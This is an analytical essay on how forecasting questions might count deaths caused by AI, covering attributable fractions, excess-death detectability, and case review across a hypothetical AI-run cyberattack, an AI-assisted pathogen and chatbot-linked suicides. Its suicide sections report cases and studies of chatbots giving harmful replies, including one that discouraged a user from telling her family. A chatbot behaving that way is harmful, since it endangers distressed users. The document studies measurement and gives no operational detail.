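When reviewers know little about a patient, they may turn to statistics. The probability of causation is the chance that a given exposed person's death was due to the exposure. Under standard assumptions it equals the attributable fraction, (RR − 1) ÷ RR, where RR is the relative risk:

| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
| --- | --- |
| 1.2 | 17% |
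| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |

It therefore passes 50% when the relative risk exceeds 2. Some American courts have used a relative risk of 2 as a threshold for deciding whether an exposure more likely than not caused a person's illness.

Using the threshold to count deaths can give a badly wrong total. Neprash and colleagues estimated that ransomware attacks raised the death rate of patients already in the hospital by 34%, a relative risk of 1.34. If 1,000 such patients died, the attacks would account for about 250 of the deaths. But each death would have only about a 25% probability of being due to the attack, so a panel using this figure and a more-likely-than-not threshold would count none. With a relative risk of 3, the panel would count all 1,000, though only about 667 would be due to the attack. Adding up the probabilities gives the right total in both cases.

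The formula is for deaths where reviewers know only the person's exposure. Evidence about a particular person, such as the man in Minamisoma whose dialysis stopped after he was evacuated, can be much more informative than the group average.

The formula also requires an unbiased relative risk, which is hard to estimate for chatbots because distressed people may use them more. It further assumes that the exposure does not merely hasten deaths that would have happened within the counting window anyway.

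### Deaths that came sooner

The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have objected to that last assumption since the 1980s. They argue that excess deaths can understate how many deaths an exposure contributed to, because someone whose death it hastened may have died within the same counting period even without the exposure.

Suppose 1,000 people are exposed to a hazard, and 100 of them would have died within a year without it. The hazard kills 50 people who would otherwise have survived the year. It also brings forward by a month the deaths of 60 of the 100 who would have died anyway. By the end of the year 150 people have died, an excess of 50, so the relative risk is 1.5 and the formula gives a probability of causation of 33%. But the hazard contributed to 110 of the 150 deaths, or 73%. A randomly chosen death was therefore more likely than not affected by the hazard, even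 though the relative risk is well below 2.

The yearly totals would be the same whether the hazard hastened none of the 100 expected deaths or all of them. The share of deaths it caused or hastened could therefore be anywhere from 33% to 100%, even assuming that it saved nobody. Narrowing that range requires data on when people died or knowledge of how the hazard kills. With a shorter counting period, some of the hastened deaths would also show up as excess deaths.

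For this reason, a relative risk below 2 does not by itself exclude deaths from the partially attributable class, which requires only that the event more likely than not contributed. The CDC's but-for test, whether someone would have died "when he/she did" without the event, would also count all 110 deaths in the example. If a question used the CDC's wording but was resolved using excess deaths, the count would be 50.

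Defenders of counting excess deaths can reply that losing a month of life is not comparable to losing decades. If the 50 additional people each lost ten years, they lost 500 years in total, while the 60 whose deaths came a month early lost five. Leaving out the hastened deaths would reduce the total years lost by only about 1%. That is a good reason for a health department to care more about the 50, but anyone writing a question with a threshold of 100 deaths still has to specify whether the other 60 count.

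### Self-driving cars and lives saved

On December 3, 2025, the creator of the Manifold market based on MIT's definition confirmed, in reply to a trader, that a large fleet of self-driving cars would count if it eventually killed more than 1,000 people, even if it was safer than human drivers. According to an AI-written summary added to the criteria, such deaths add up over time, provided that the AI system is blamed for them under the market's other rules.

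This makes the market's toll a gross count. Suppose the fleet kills 1,000 people over eight years, on journeys where human drivers would have killed 5,000. The gross count is 1,000, and the market could resolve yes, even though excess deaths, a net figure, would be −4,000.

The but-for test can give either answer, depending on whether we apply it to each death or to the whole population. Most of the 1,000 people killed would probably have lived without the fleet, because any particular person's chance of dying in a crash is small. Testing each death therefore gives a toll of nearly 1,000, while testing the population gives 4,000 fewer deaths. The fleet saved almost 5,000 people, and although nobody can identify them, they are mostly different people from those it killed.

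Other questions would count deaths from the same fleet differently. The Manifold market with the but-for test excludes cumulative damage from multiple incidents, so it would resolve no unless a single incident was large enough. Carlini's question includes deaths for which self-driving cars are at fault, but only those within a three-day period. If the cars were at fault for about 122,000 deaths a year, any ordinary three-day period could reach 1,000 deaths and count as a catastrophe without any unusual event.

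A gross count has a legitimate use, since a family whose relative died in a crash has a claim against the manufacturer regardless of how many other people the cars saved. But the count rises as a technology spreads, so a safe fleet that drives billions of miles can have a higher toll than a dangerous one that drives a few million. Judging danger from the toll also requires the number of miles driven and the death rate of human drivers.

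For cars, investigators can at least produce a gross count, because they can identify the vehicle, place and time of each crash. Deaths caused by medical AI are harder to count. Suppose a trial finds 450 deaths in hospitals that use an AI system and 500 in similar hospitals that don't. The system may have saved 50 patients and killed none, or saved 80 and killed 30. The trial would show 50 fewer deaths either way, and only a review of individual deaths could identify any of the 30.

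### When births offset deaths

Questions about the largest disasters can also be net of births. In Tamay (2018), *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%*, Metaculus forecasters predict whether the population will fall by that much during any five-year period, so births offset deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey instead asked whether more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period would die by its end, which leaves births out.

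The two thresholds could require very different numbers of deaths. In a world of 8.1 billion people, with 61 million deaths and 130 million births a year, ten percent of the population is 810 million. About 300 million people would die over five years anyway, so the institute's threshold, read literally, requires roughly 500 million additional deaths. For the population itself to fall by 810 million, deaths would also have to offset 650 million births, so nearly 1.2 billion additional deaths would be needed. That number would be lower if births fell during the catastrophe, as they probably would.

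Forecasters nevertheless gave the harder threshold a higher probability. In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters put the chance of a 10% fall in population by 2100, from any cause, at 35%. The median expert in the institute's survey put the chance of losing 10% of people by 2100 at 15%, even assuming rapid AI progress. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap probably reflects their views of the world more than the questions' wording.

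## Settling three AI cases: a cyberattack, an engineered pathogen and chatbot-linked suicides

Forecasters on Metaculus have predicted COVID-19 deaths under several definitions, and the site has resolved those questions. The answers depended heavily on the source and the type of death toll used. An AI disaster would raise the same problem, and someone would also have to establish what the AI did.

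### COVID-19 questions that have resolved

The Metaculus question *How many excess deaths will the United States experience during COVID-19* (ethulin, 2021) covered March 8, 2020 to the end of 2021. Forecasters predicted 892,000 deaths, and Metaculus resolved the question at 961,328 in February 2022, less than eight weeks after the period ended. According to *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026), final US death statistics typically come out 11 months after the year ends. The provisional count for 2024 was slightly below the final one, so waiting for final figures could have changed the answer slightly.

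Another question, *What will be The Economist's estimated global excess deaths due to COVID-19* (literallytrevor, 2021), included its source in the title. It resolved at 21 million on January 1, 2023, close to the forecast of 21.5 million. WHO's current total, excluding deaths in 2023, is 18.8 million excess deaths for the same period. The two estimates are compatible, since WHO's figure falls within The Economist's range of 16 to 28.1 million, as quoted in *CarwilBJ's Twitter Archive*. But a question about whether the toll exceeded 20 million would have resolved yes using The Economist's estimate and no using WHO's.

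A count of confirmed deaths was far lower. *What will be the total number of confirmed COVID-19 deaths globally* (TomL, 2021) resolved at 6.67 million for almost exactly the same period.

Forecasters did much worse on an early question, *How many people will die as a result of the 2019 novel coronavirus* (Jgalt, 2020), which left more room for interpretation, at least in its title. They predicted 2.04 million deaths before 2021, and Metaculus resolved the question at 5.08 million in May 2022. WHO's current figures imply about 3.6 million excess deaths in 2020 and a little over 1.8 million reported COVID-19 deaths. The forecasters were probably predicting something close to the reported count. Their answer was reasonable for that count, but the figure used to resolve the question was 2.5 times as high.

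### How large an excess has to be

Before choosing a threshold, a question writer can check whether excess deaths could reveal a toll of that size. A rough rule is:

smallest visible excess ≈ 1.96 × √(expected deaths × φ)

Here φ is the dispersion factor, the variance of the number of deaths divided by its average. If deaths are independent, they follow a Poisson distribution and φ is 1. In practice deaths vary more than this, because influenza or a heat wave affects many people at once. If the variance is four times the average, φ is 4 and the smallest visible excess is twice as large as in the Poisson case.

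An excess is "visible" if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. A true excess exactly at the threshold would be detected only about half the time, because chance is as likely to lower the observed number as to raise it. For an 80% chance of detection, the multiplier is 2.8 instead of 1.96.

The dispersion factor φ depends on the place and the length of the window. From 2011 to 2019, the new British method's annual estimates of excess deaths differed from zero by about 12,500 on average. The UK has roughly 600,000 deaths a year, so chance alone would produce an average difference of about 620. The UK's dispersion factor for a whole year is therefore around 400, though part of that reflects severe influenza seasons. A question writer should estimate φ from earlier years, for the same population and number of weeks.

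### A cyberattack on hospitals and power

Suppose an AI system carries out a cyberattack that disables the hospitals and power grid of a region with 3 million people for three weeks. At 9 deaths per 1,000 people a year, about 1,560 people would normally die there in that time. The smallest visible excess is about 77 deaths (5%) if φ is 1 and 155 deaths (10%) if φ is 4.

An attack this severe would probably exceed both. The 2003 blackout in New York City raised deaths from disease by an estimated 25% over about two days, and ransomware raised the death rate of patients already in American hospitals by 34%. If deaths in the region rose by 25%, the excess would be 390, plus or minus 155. That range, 235 to 545, would be convincing evidence of more than 100 deaths and fewer than 1,000, but it would not establish whether the toll exceeded 300.

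A comparison region removes shared fluctuations but adds its own chance variation, so it helps only if it removes more variation than it adds. The table assumes that every region has 1,560 expected deaths and that φ is 4 before any comparison.

| Comparison | Smallest visible excess |
| --- | --- |
| None | 155 |
| One region, with no shared fluctuations | 219 |
| One region, with only chance variation left after the comparison | 110 |
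| Average of ten regions, with only chance variation left | 81 |

Using one comparison region of equal size improves the estimate only if the two regions share more than half of their variance. Researchers can check this with data from earlier years.

Case review can provide an independent check. In this example, 1,950 people die during the three weeks. Suppose a panel examines the files of 400 of them, chosen at random, and concludes that 60 would have survived the three weeks if the hospitals and power had been working. That is 15%, which implies about 290 deaths across the region, with a confidence interval of about 225 to 360. The excess of 390 has an interval of 235 to 545, so the two estimates broadly agree.

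A much lower figure from the panel would have suggested that the files were missing information about delayed ambulances or failed equipment, or that another cause, such as a heat wave, had raised deaths. A much higher figure might have meant that the attack also prevented some deaths, for example by keeping cars off the road.

Neither figure includes patients who die months later because the attack delayed their treatment. The region's total deaths would be little use for finding them, because 27,000 deaths are expected over a year and, even if φ stays at 4, the smallest visible excess is about 640. Following the patients whose treatment the hospitals postponed would work better. If there are 5,000 of them and 200 would normally die within a year, the smallest visible increase is about 28 deaths, so a 20% rise (40 deaths) would show up but a 10% rise (20 deaths) would not.

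None of these methods can show whether an AI system ran the attack. To determine that, investigators would need the attackers' software, records from the affected networks, and account data from the company whose model the attackers used. The death toll and the AI's role are separate findings, which different organizations may make at different times.

### A pathogen made with AI help

If a group used an AI system to help design a virus that then spread around the world, excess deaths would be the best measure of the toll. Doctors might recognize the new disease, but most deaths worldwide never reach global statistics with a usable cause. WHO found that only about 12 million of the estimated 61 million deaths in 2023 had meaningful cause-of-death information.

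Excess mortality includes deaths from disruption, so it is a suitable measure of how many people died because of the pathogen's release. It could be higher or lower than the number who died from infection.

The detection rule is misleading for a global toll. With 61 million expected deaths and φ equal to 1, the rule implies that an excess of only about 15,000 would be detectable, but even a 1% error in the baseline would be about 40 times that. If a virus killed 500,000 people spread evenly over the world and the year, researchers might not be able to detect the deaths in the global total. They could easily detect them if most occurred in a few countries over a few weeks.

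Even an accurate death toll would not show whether the virus came from an animal, a laboratory that used no AI, or a group that an AI system had guided through every step. The genome might show signs of engineering, but not whose advice the engineers had followed. Investigators would need evidence such as chat records, laboratory notes and testimony to establish AI's role.

Investigators would then have to judge how much the help mattered. There are several possibilities:

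- The group could not have made the virus without AI. Under a but-for test, every death from the release counts.
- The group would have released the same virus two years later without AI. The deaths count if the test is whether people would have died when they did, but many do not if the question is whether they would have died of the virus eventually.
- The group would have released a less contagious virus without AI. Only the additional deaths count, and estimating them requires a model of an epidemic that never happened.

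This investigation could take much longer than counting the deaths. More than five years after COVID-19 appeared, scientists and governments still disagreed about where the virus came from, although estimates of its global death toll had been available for years.

Question writers therefore need a rule for investigations that are unresolved at the deadline. The simplest is that the question resolves no, but the forecast then also depends on whether AI's role can be proven in time. If forecasters see a 10% chance that an AI-assisted pathogen will kill a million people, and a 50% chance that investigators could then prove AI's role by the deadline, they should forecast 5%. A reader who took that as the probability of the disaster would underestimate it by half.

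It is clearer to ask separately whether a pandemic will kill a million people and whether an official investigation will conclude that the pathogen's makers needed AI. The first question can resolve on schedule even if the second never gets a satisfactory answer.

### The limits of suicide statistics

National statistics could fail to show even a substantial number of suicides linked to chatbots. Ahmad and colleagues report 48,824 suicides in the United States in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. With about 49,000 expected deaths and φ equal to 1, the smallest visible excess is about 430. If chatbots caused 400 additional suicides in a year, the total would still be within normal variation, even if the expected number were known exactly.

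Nobody knows exactly how many suicides to expect in a given year. If researchers used the previous year's total as the baseline, chance variation in both years would raise the margin of error to about 610. Suicides fell by roughly 500 from 2023 to 2024, and experts could not say exactly why, according to Newsday. The way certifiers record suicides may also change over time. KFF's *Suicide Deaths* notes that they may record some as accidental overdoses.

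Population data can reveal much larger effects. Patel, Liu and Jena studied deaths after July 2022, when the United States introduced 988, a short number for its suicide and crisis line. Through 2024, there were more than 4,300 fewer suicides than expected among people aged 15 to 34, a shortfall of 11%, according to Scientific American. That implies about 39,000 expected deaths, for which the margin from chance alone is only about 390.

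The fall is real, but its cause is less certain. According to the summary in AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, the crisis line "may be contributing" to it. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the new number launched, so the comparison with the baseline also includes any effect of chatbots. The data would look the same if chatbots had caused 1,000 suicides in this age group while other changes prevented 5,300, or if chatbots had prevented some.

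National totals can still be evidence against an enormous toll. Suicides hardly changed between 2024 and 2025, so if chatbots caused 5,000 more in 2025 than in 2024, other suicides must have fallen by about the same number.

### Why suicidal conversations are not a death count

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate was still 0.15%, that would be about 1.35 million people a week.

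This figure measures how often people in danger talk to ChatGPT, and most people in danger survive. CDC's *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts* reports that an estimated 2.9 million Americans aged 12 and over attempted suicide in 2024, about 59 for every suicide. Many more people think about suicide without attempting it. Weekly figures also count many of the same people repeatedly, so multiplying them by 52 would overstate the yearly total.

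Some of the flagged users may not be suicidal. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to tolerate false positives to find enough real cases. Suppose 500 of every million users are planning suicide. A system that detects 80% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 400 people correctly and about 1,000 incorrectly. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve, so a rise from one report to the next might reflect a new way of measuring.

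Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if chatbots had no effect, so even a list of users who later died would include people whose deaths ChatGPT did not cause. Newsday gives a US suicide rate of 13.7 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 2,400 of 900 million users would die by suicide in an average week without any effect from chatbots. The real number could be quite different, because ChatGPT's users live all over the world and differ from the US population.

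Researchers need to compare deaths among otherwise similar people who did and did not use chatbots. As of August 2026, no study had followed young people over time to see how chatbots affected their suicide risk, according to *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026), a review by staff of a text-message crisis service. The review found that most studies had instead tested how chatbots replied to invented messages. Those tests can identify dangerous replies, but they can't measure how many people die because of them.

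### Reviewing individual suicides

The existing collections of cases are not random samples. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analyzed 185 reports that people volunteered about harm to their own mental health or that of someone close to them. Four described a suicide. The researchers call the results preliminary signal detection, not evidence of prevalence or causality. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* found at least three suicides or suicide attempts in which relatives or clinicians believed a chatbot had contributed, but its evidence came from news stories.

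In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal organization representing families, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Families who sue are probably not typical of all families who lose someone.

Clinicians have documented a few cases directly. Ozcosar, Köse and Kulacaoğlu Öztürk (2026), in *From Digital Companion to Suicide Facilitator*, describe a 27-year-old man with recurrent depression who attempted suicide two weeks after a ten-day conversation with Google's Gemini. They confirmed the attempt and the conversation, but his depression already raised his risk of suicide, and a single case can't show whether he would have attempted suicide without the chatbot.

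A review panel would also need the chats. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) describes Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who told ChatGPT about her suicidal thoughts but did not tell her therapist, her parents or her best friend. A panel that interviewed all of them would have learned nothing about the conversations. To estimate a national toll, the panel would have to request chat records for every suicide in a random sample, whether or not anyone suspected a chatbot was involved.

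### Comparing chat records

A case-control study could use the same records to estimate the effect of chatbots by comparing the past chatbot use of people who died by suicide with that of similar living people. The main obstacle is again that distressed people may use chatbots more. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) recruited people with psychiatric diagnoses or serious mental health problems, including suicidal thoughts, who had turned to AI for support when in distress.

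To see how badly this could distort the result, suppose 40% of people in severe distress use a chatbot for support, compared with 10% of everyone else, and the chatbot has no effect on suicide.

| | 1,000 people who died by suicide | 1,000 living people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In severe distress | 800 | 200 |
| Chatbot users among them | 320 | 80 |
| Not in severe distress | 200 | 800 |
| Chatbot users among them | 20 | 80 |
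| All chatbot users | 340 | 160 |

The odds of having used a chatbot are 340 to 660 in the group that died and 160 to 840 in the other, an odds ratio of 2.7. Because suicide is rare, this is close to the relative risk. The attributable fraction would be 63%, and a careless analyst would attribute 214 of the 340 users' deaths to the chatbot, although it caused none of them.

Comparing only people in similar distress would fix the problem in this example, because chatbot use is equally common in both groups at each level of distress. In practice, researchers would need more than medical records to measure distress, because those records would have missed what Rottenberg told ChatGPT.

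A better design would compare users who had told a chatbot about similar suicidal thoughts but received different kinds of replies. For example, researchers could check whether the users who died were more likely to have received a reply that discouraged them from telling their families. This would avoid comparing distressed people with people who are doing well, but some bias would remain because a user's persistence could affect both the replies and the risk of suicide.

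Such a study could detect a toll too small to see in national statistics. Suppose a harmful type of reply doubles the risk of suicide, and 1% of people who die by suicide received it. In a country with 49,000 suicides, the reply would have caused about 245 of them. A study comparing 5,000 people who died by suicide with 5,000 living people would find the reply in the records of about 50 of the dead and 25 of the living, giving an odds ratio of 2.0 with a confidence interval of 1.2 to 3.3. The estimated toll would be roughly 100 to 340 deaths, ignoring the uncertainty about how common the reply is.

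The study would need death records, chat records and a legal basis for linking them. The companies that hold the chats are also being sued, so independent researchers should select the cases and run the analysis. Deleted chats could still bias the results if people who died were more likely to have erased them.

### Learning from product changes

Researchers could also compare suicides among users before and after changes to chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025 and said in February 2026 that it would soon let adults designate a trusted contact. It also described a later update that uses "safety summaries" to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. If such changes prevent suicides, deaths should fall after each one.

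The likely effects are too small to detect in national data. OpenAI estimated that its October 2025 update reduced unsatisfactory replies in conversations about suicide and self-harm by 65%. If such replies had been causing 300 US suicides a year and the update prevented 65% of them, there would be 195 fewer suicides a year. That is less than half the smallest detectable change, even if nothing else affected suicides that year.

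A company could instead give a safety feature to a random half of its users first. If a chatbot had 100 million American users, 13,700 of them would normally die by suicide each year. The two halves would have to differ by about 230 deaths over a year for the difference to be detectable. If the feature had the same effect as before, the real difference would be about 98, because only half the users would benefit.

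The comparison would be more sensitive if it covered only users who had expressed suicidal intent. If 1,000 people in each half of that group would normally die, it could detect a difference of about 88 deaths. But withholding a promising feature from suicidal people for a year would be hard to justify. A company that needs several weeks to introduce a feature anyway could randomly choose when each user gets it, though a study that short could detect only a very large effect.

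### A model resolution clause

The clause below covers the choices that the COVID-19 questions and the three AI cases depend on. The question writer fills in the brackets before forecasting begins.

> This question resolves yes if [the event or AI system] caused at least [N] deaths.
>
> 1. **Causal test.** A death counts if the person would have survived the counting window without [the event or the AI system's replies]. For an event, an official investigation must also conclude that, more likely than not, the event would not have happened without AI.
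> 2. **Population.** The count covers people who were in [place] when [the event or window] began, wherever they died.
> 3. **Window.** The count covers deaths from [date] to [date].
> 4. **Estimator.** The toll is [publisher]'s estimate using [method]. It [does or does not] subtract lives saved.
> 5. **Version.** The question uses the latest version available on [date]. Later revisions do not change the answer.
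> 6. **Threshold.** The central estimate must be at least [N].
> 7. **Fallback.** If the investigation or estimate is missing on that date, five experts named in advance decide by majority vote within six months, using the same definitions. They publish their votes and reasons. If a majority finds the evidence insufficient, the question resolves no.

Under the causal test, a death counts if the person would otherwise have survived the counting window. Using the window rather than the exact time of death makes the test match what excess deaths measure.

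Using the central estimate is also a deliberate choice. In the cyberattack example with a margin of 155, suppose the threshold is 200 deaths. The table shows how often each rule would resolve the question yes:

| True toll | Central estimate of at least 200 | Lower bound of at least 200 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 | 26% | Less than 1% |
| 300 | 90% | 24% |

Requiring the lower bound to reach the threshold almost eliminates false positives, but it would miss a true toll of 300 about three times out of four. That rule might suit a law that imposes penalties, but the central estimate is better for a forecast, where a false negative is as bad as a false positive.

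Here is how the clause could apply to the three cases:

| Part | Cyberattack | Pathogen | Chatbot suicides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population | The attacked region | The world | United States |
| Window | Three weeks | Two years | One calendar year |
| Estimator | Statistical office, using comparison regions | WHO excess deaths | Independent case-control study with chat records |
| Version date | One year after the attack | Three years after the window closes | Two years after the window closes |
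| Likely weak point | Proof that AI ran the attack | Proof that the makers needed AI | No qualifying study |

The clause works well for the cyberattack. If investigators establish AI's role, an excess of 390 deaths means that a question with a threshold of 100 or 300 deaths resolves yes and one with a threshold of 1,000 resolves no. The population rule includes patients whom ambulances took to other regions, although the statistical office would have to trace them.

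For the pathogen, the version date has to be late because WHO's estimate for 2023 appeared in its 2026 report, and its estimates for earlier years had changed by then. The panel would probably have to decide AI's role, but it could rely on WHO for the number of deaths.

The clause is least reliable for chatbot-linked suicides. The causal test is clear, but no study of the required kind existed by August 2026, so the panel would have to decide both the cause and the number of deaths for any question written then.

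### Are panels too subjective?

Critics can fairly object that a panel replaces measurement with opinion, and that forecasters will end up predicting what the panelists say. Experts do disagree about chatbots. When OpenAI asked clinicians whether particular replies to people in mental health crises were desirable, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. Clinicians who each picked half the replies at random as desirable would have agreed about half the time.

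One reply is that official tolls also depend on judgment, such as the British choice of a five-year baseline. If a panel publishes its votes, readers can at least see how much its members disagreed.

Majority voting also helps when there is only one question to answer. If two experts agree 74% of the time and their errors are independent and equally likely in both directions, each is right about 85% of the time, and a majority of five is right about 97% of the time. A real panel would do worse because its members share training, evidence and assumptions, but it still seems acceptable for deciding whether AI was necessary for one well-documented attack.

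Counting rare deaths is much harder. Suppose a panel reviews 1,000 randomly chosen US suicides, and chatbots caused five of them. Each case represents 49 suicides nationally, so the correct estimate is 245. If the panel identifies all five but also wrongly attributes 1% of the other 995 to chatbots, it will count about 15 deaths, and the national estimate will triple to 735. A question with a threshold of 500 deaths would then resolve yes because of the panel's mistakes.

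A panel could test itself on cases with a known answer, such as suicides from before chatbots existed, with dates and references to technology removed. But those files would contain no chats, so the panel could not use them to test how reviewers interpret a disturbing conversation. Until an independent study estimates chatbots' effect, a better question would be how many times coroners or courts will find, by a stated date, that a chatbot contributed to a suicide. That number would not be a national death toll, but anyone with access to the rulings could check it.
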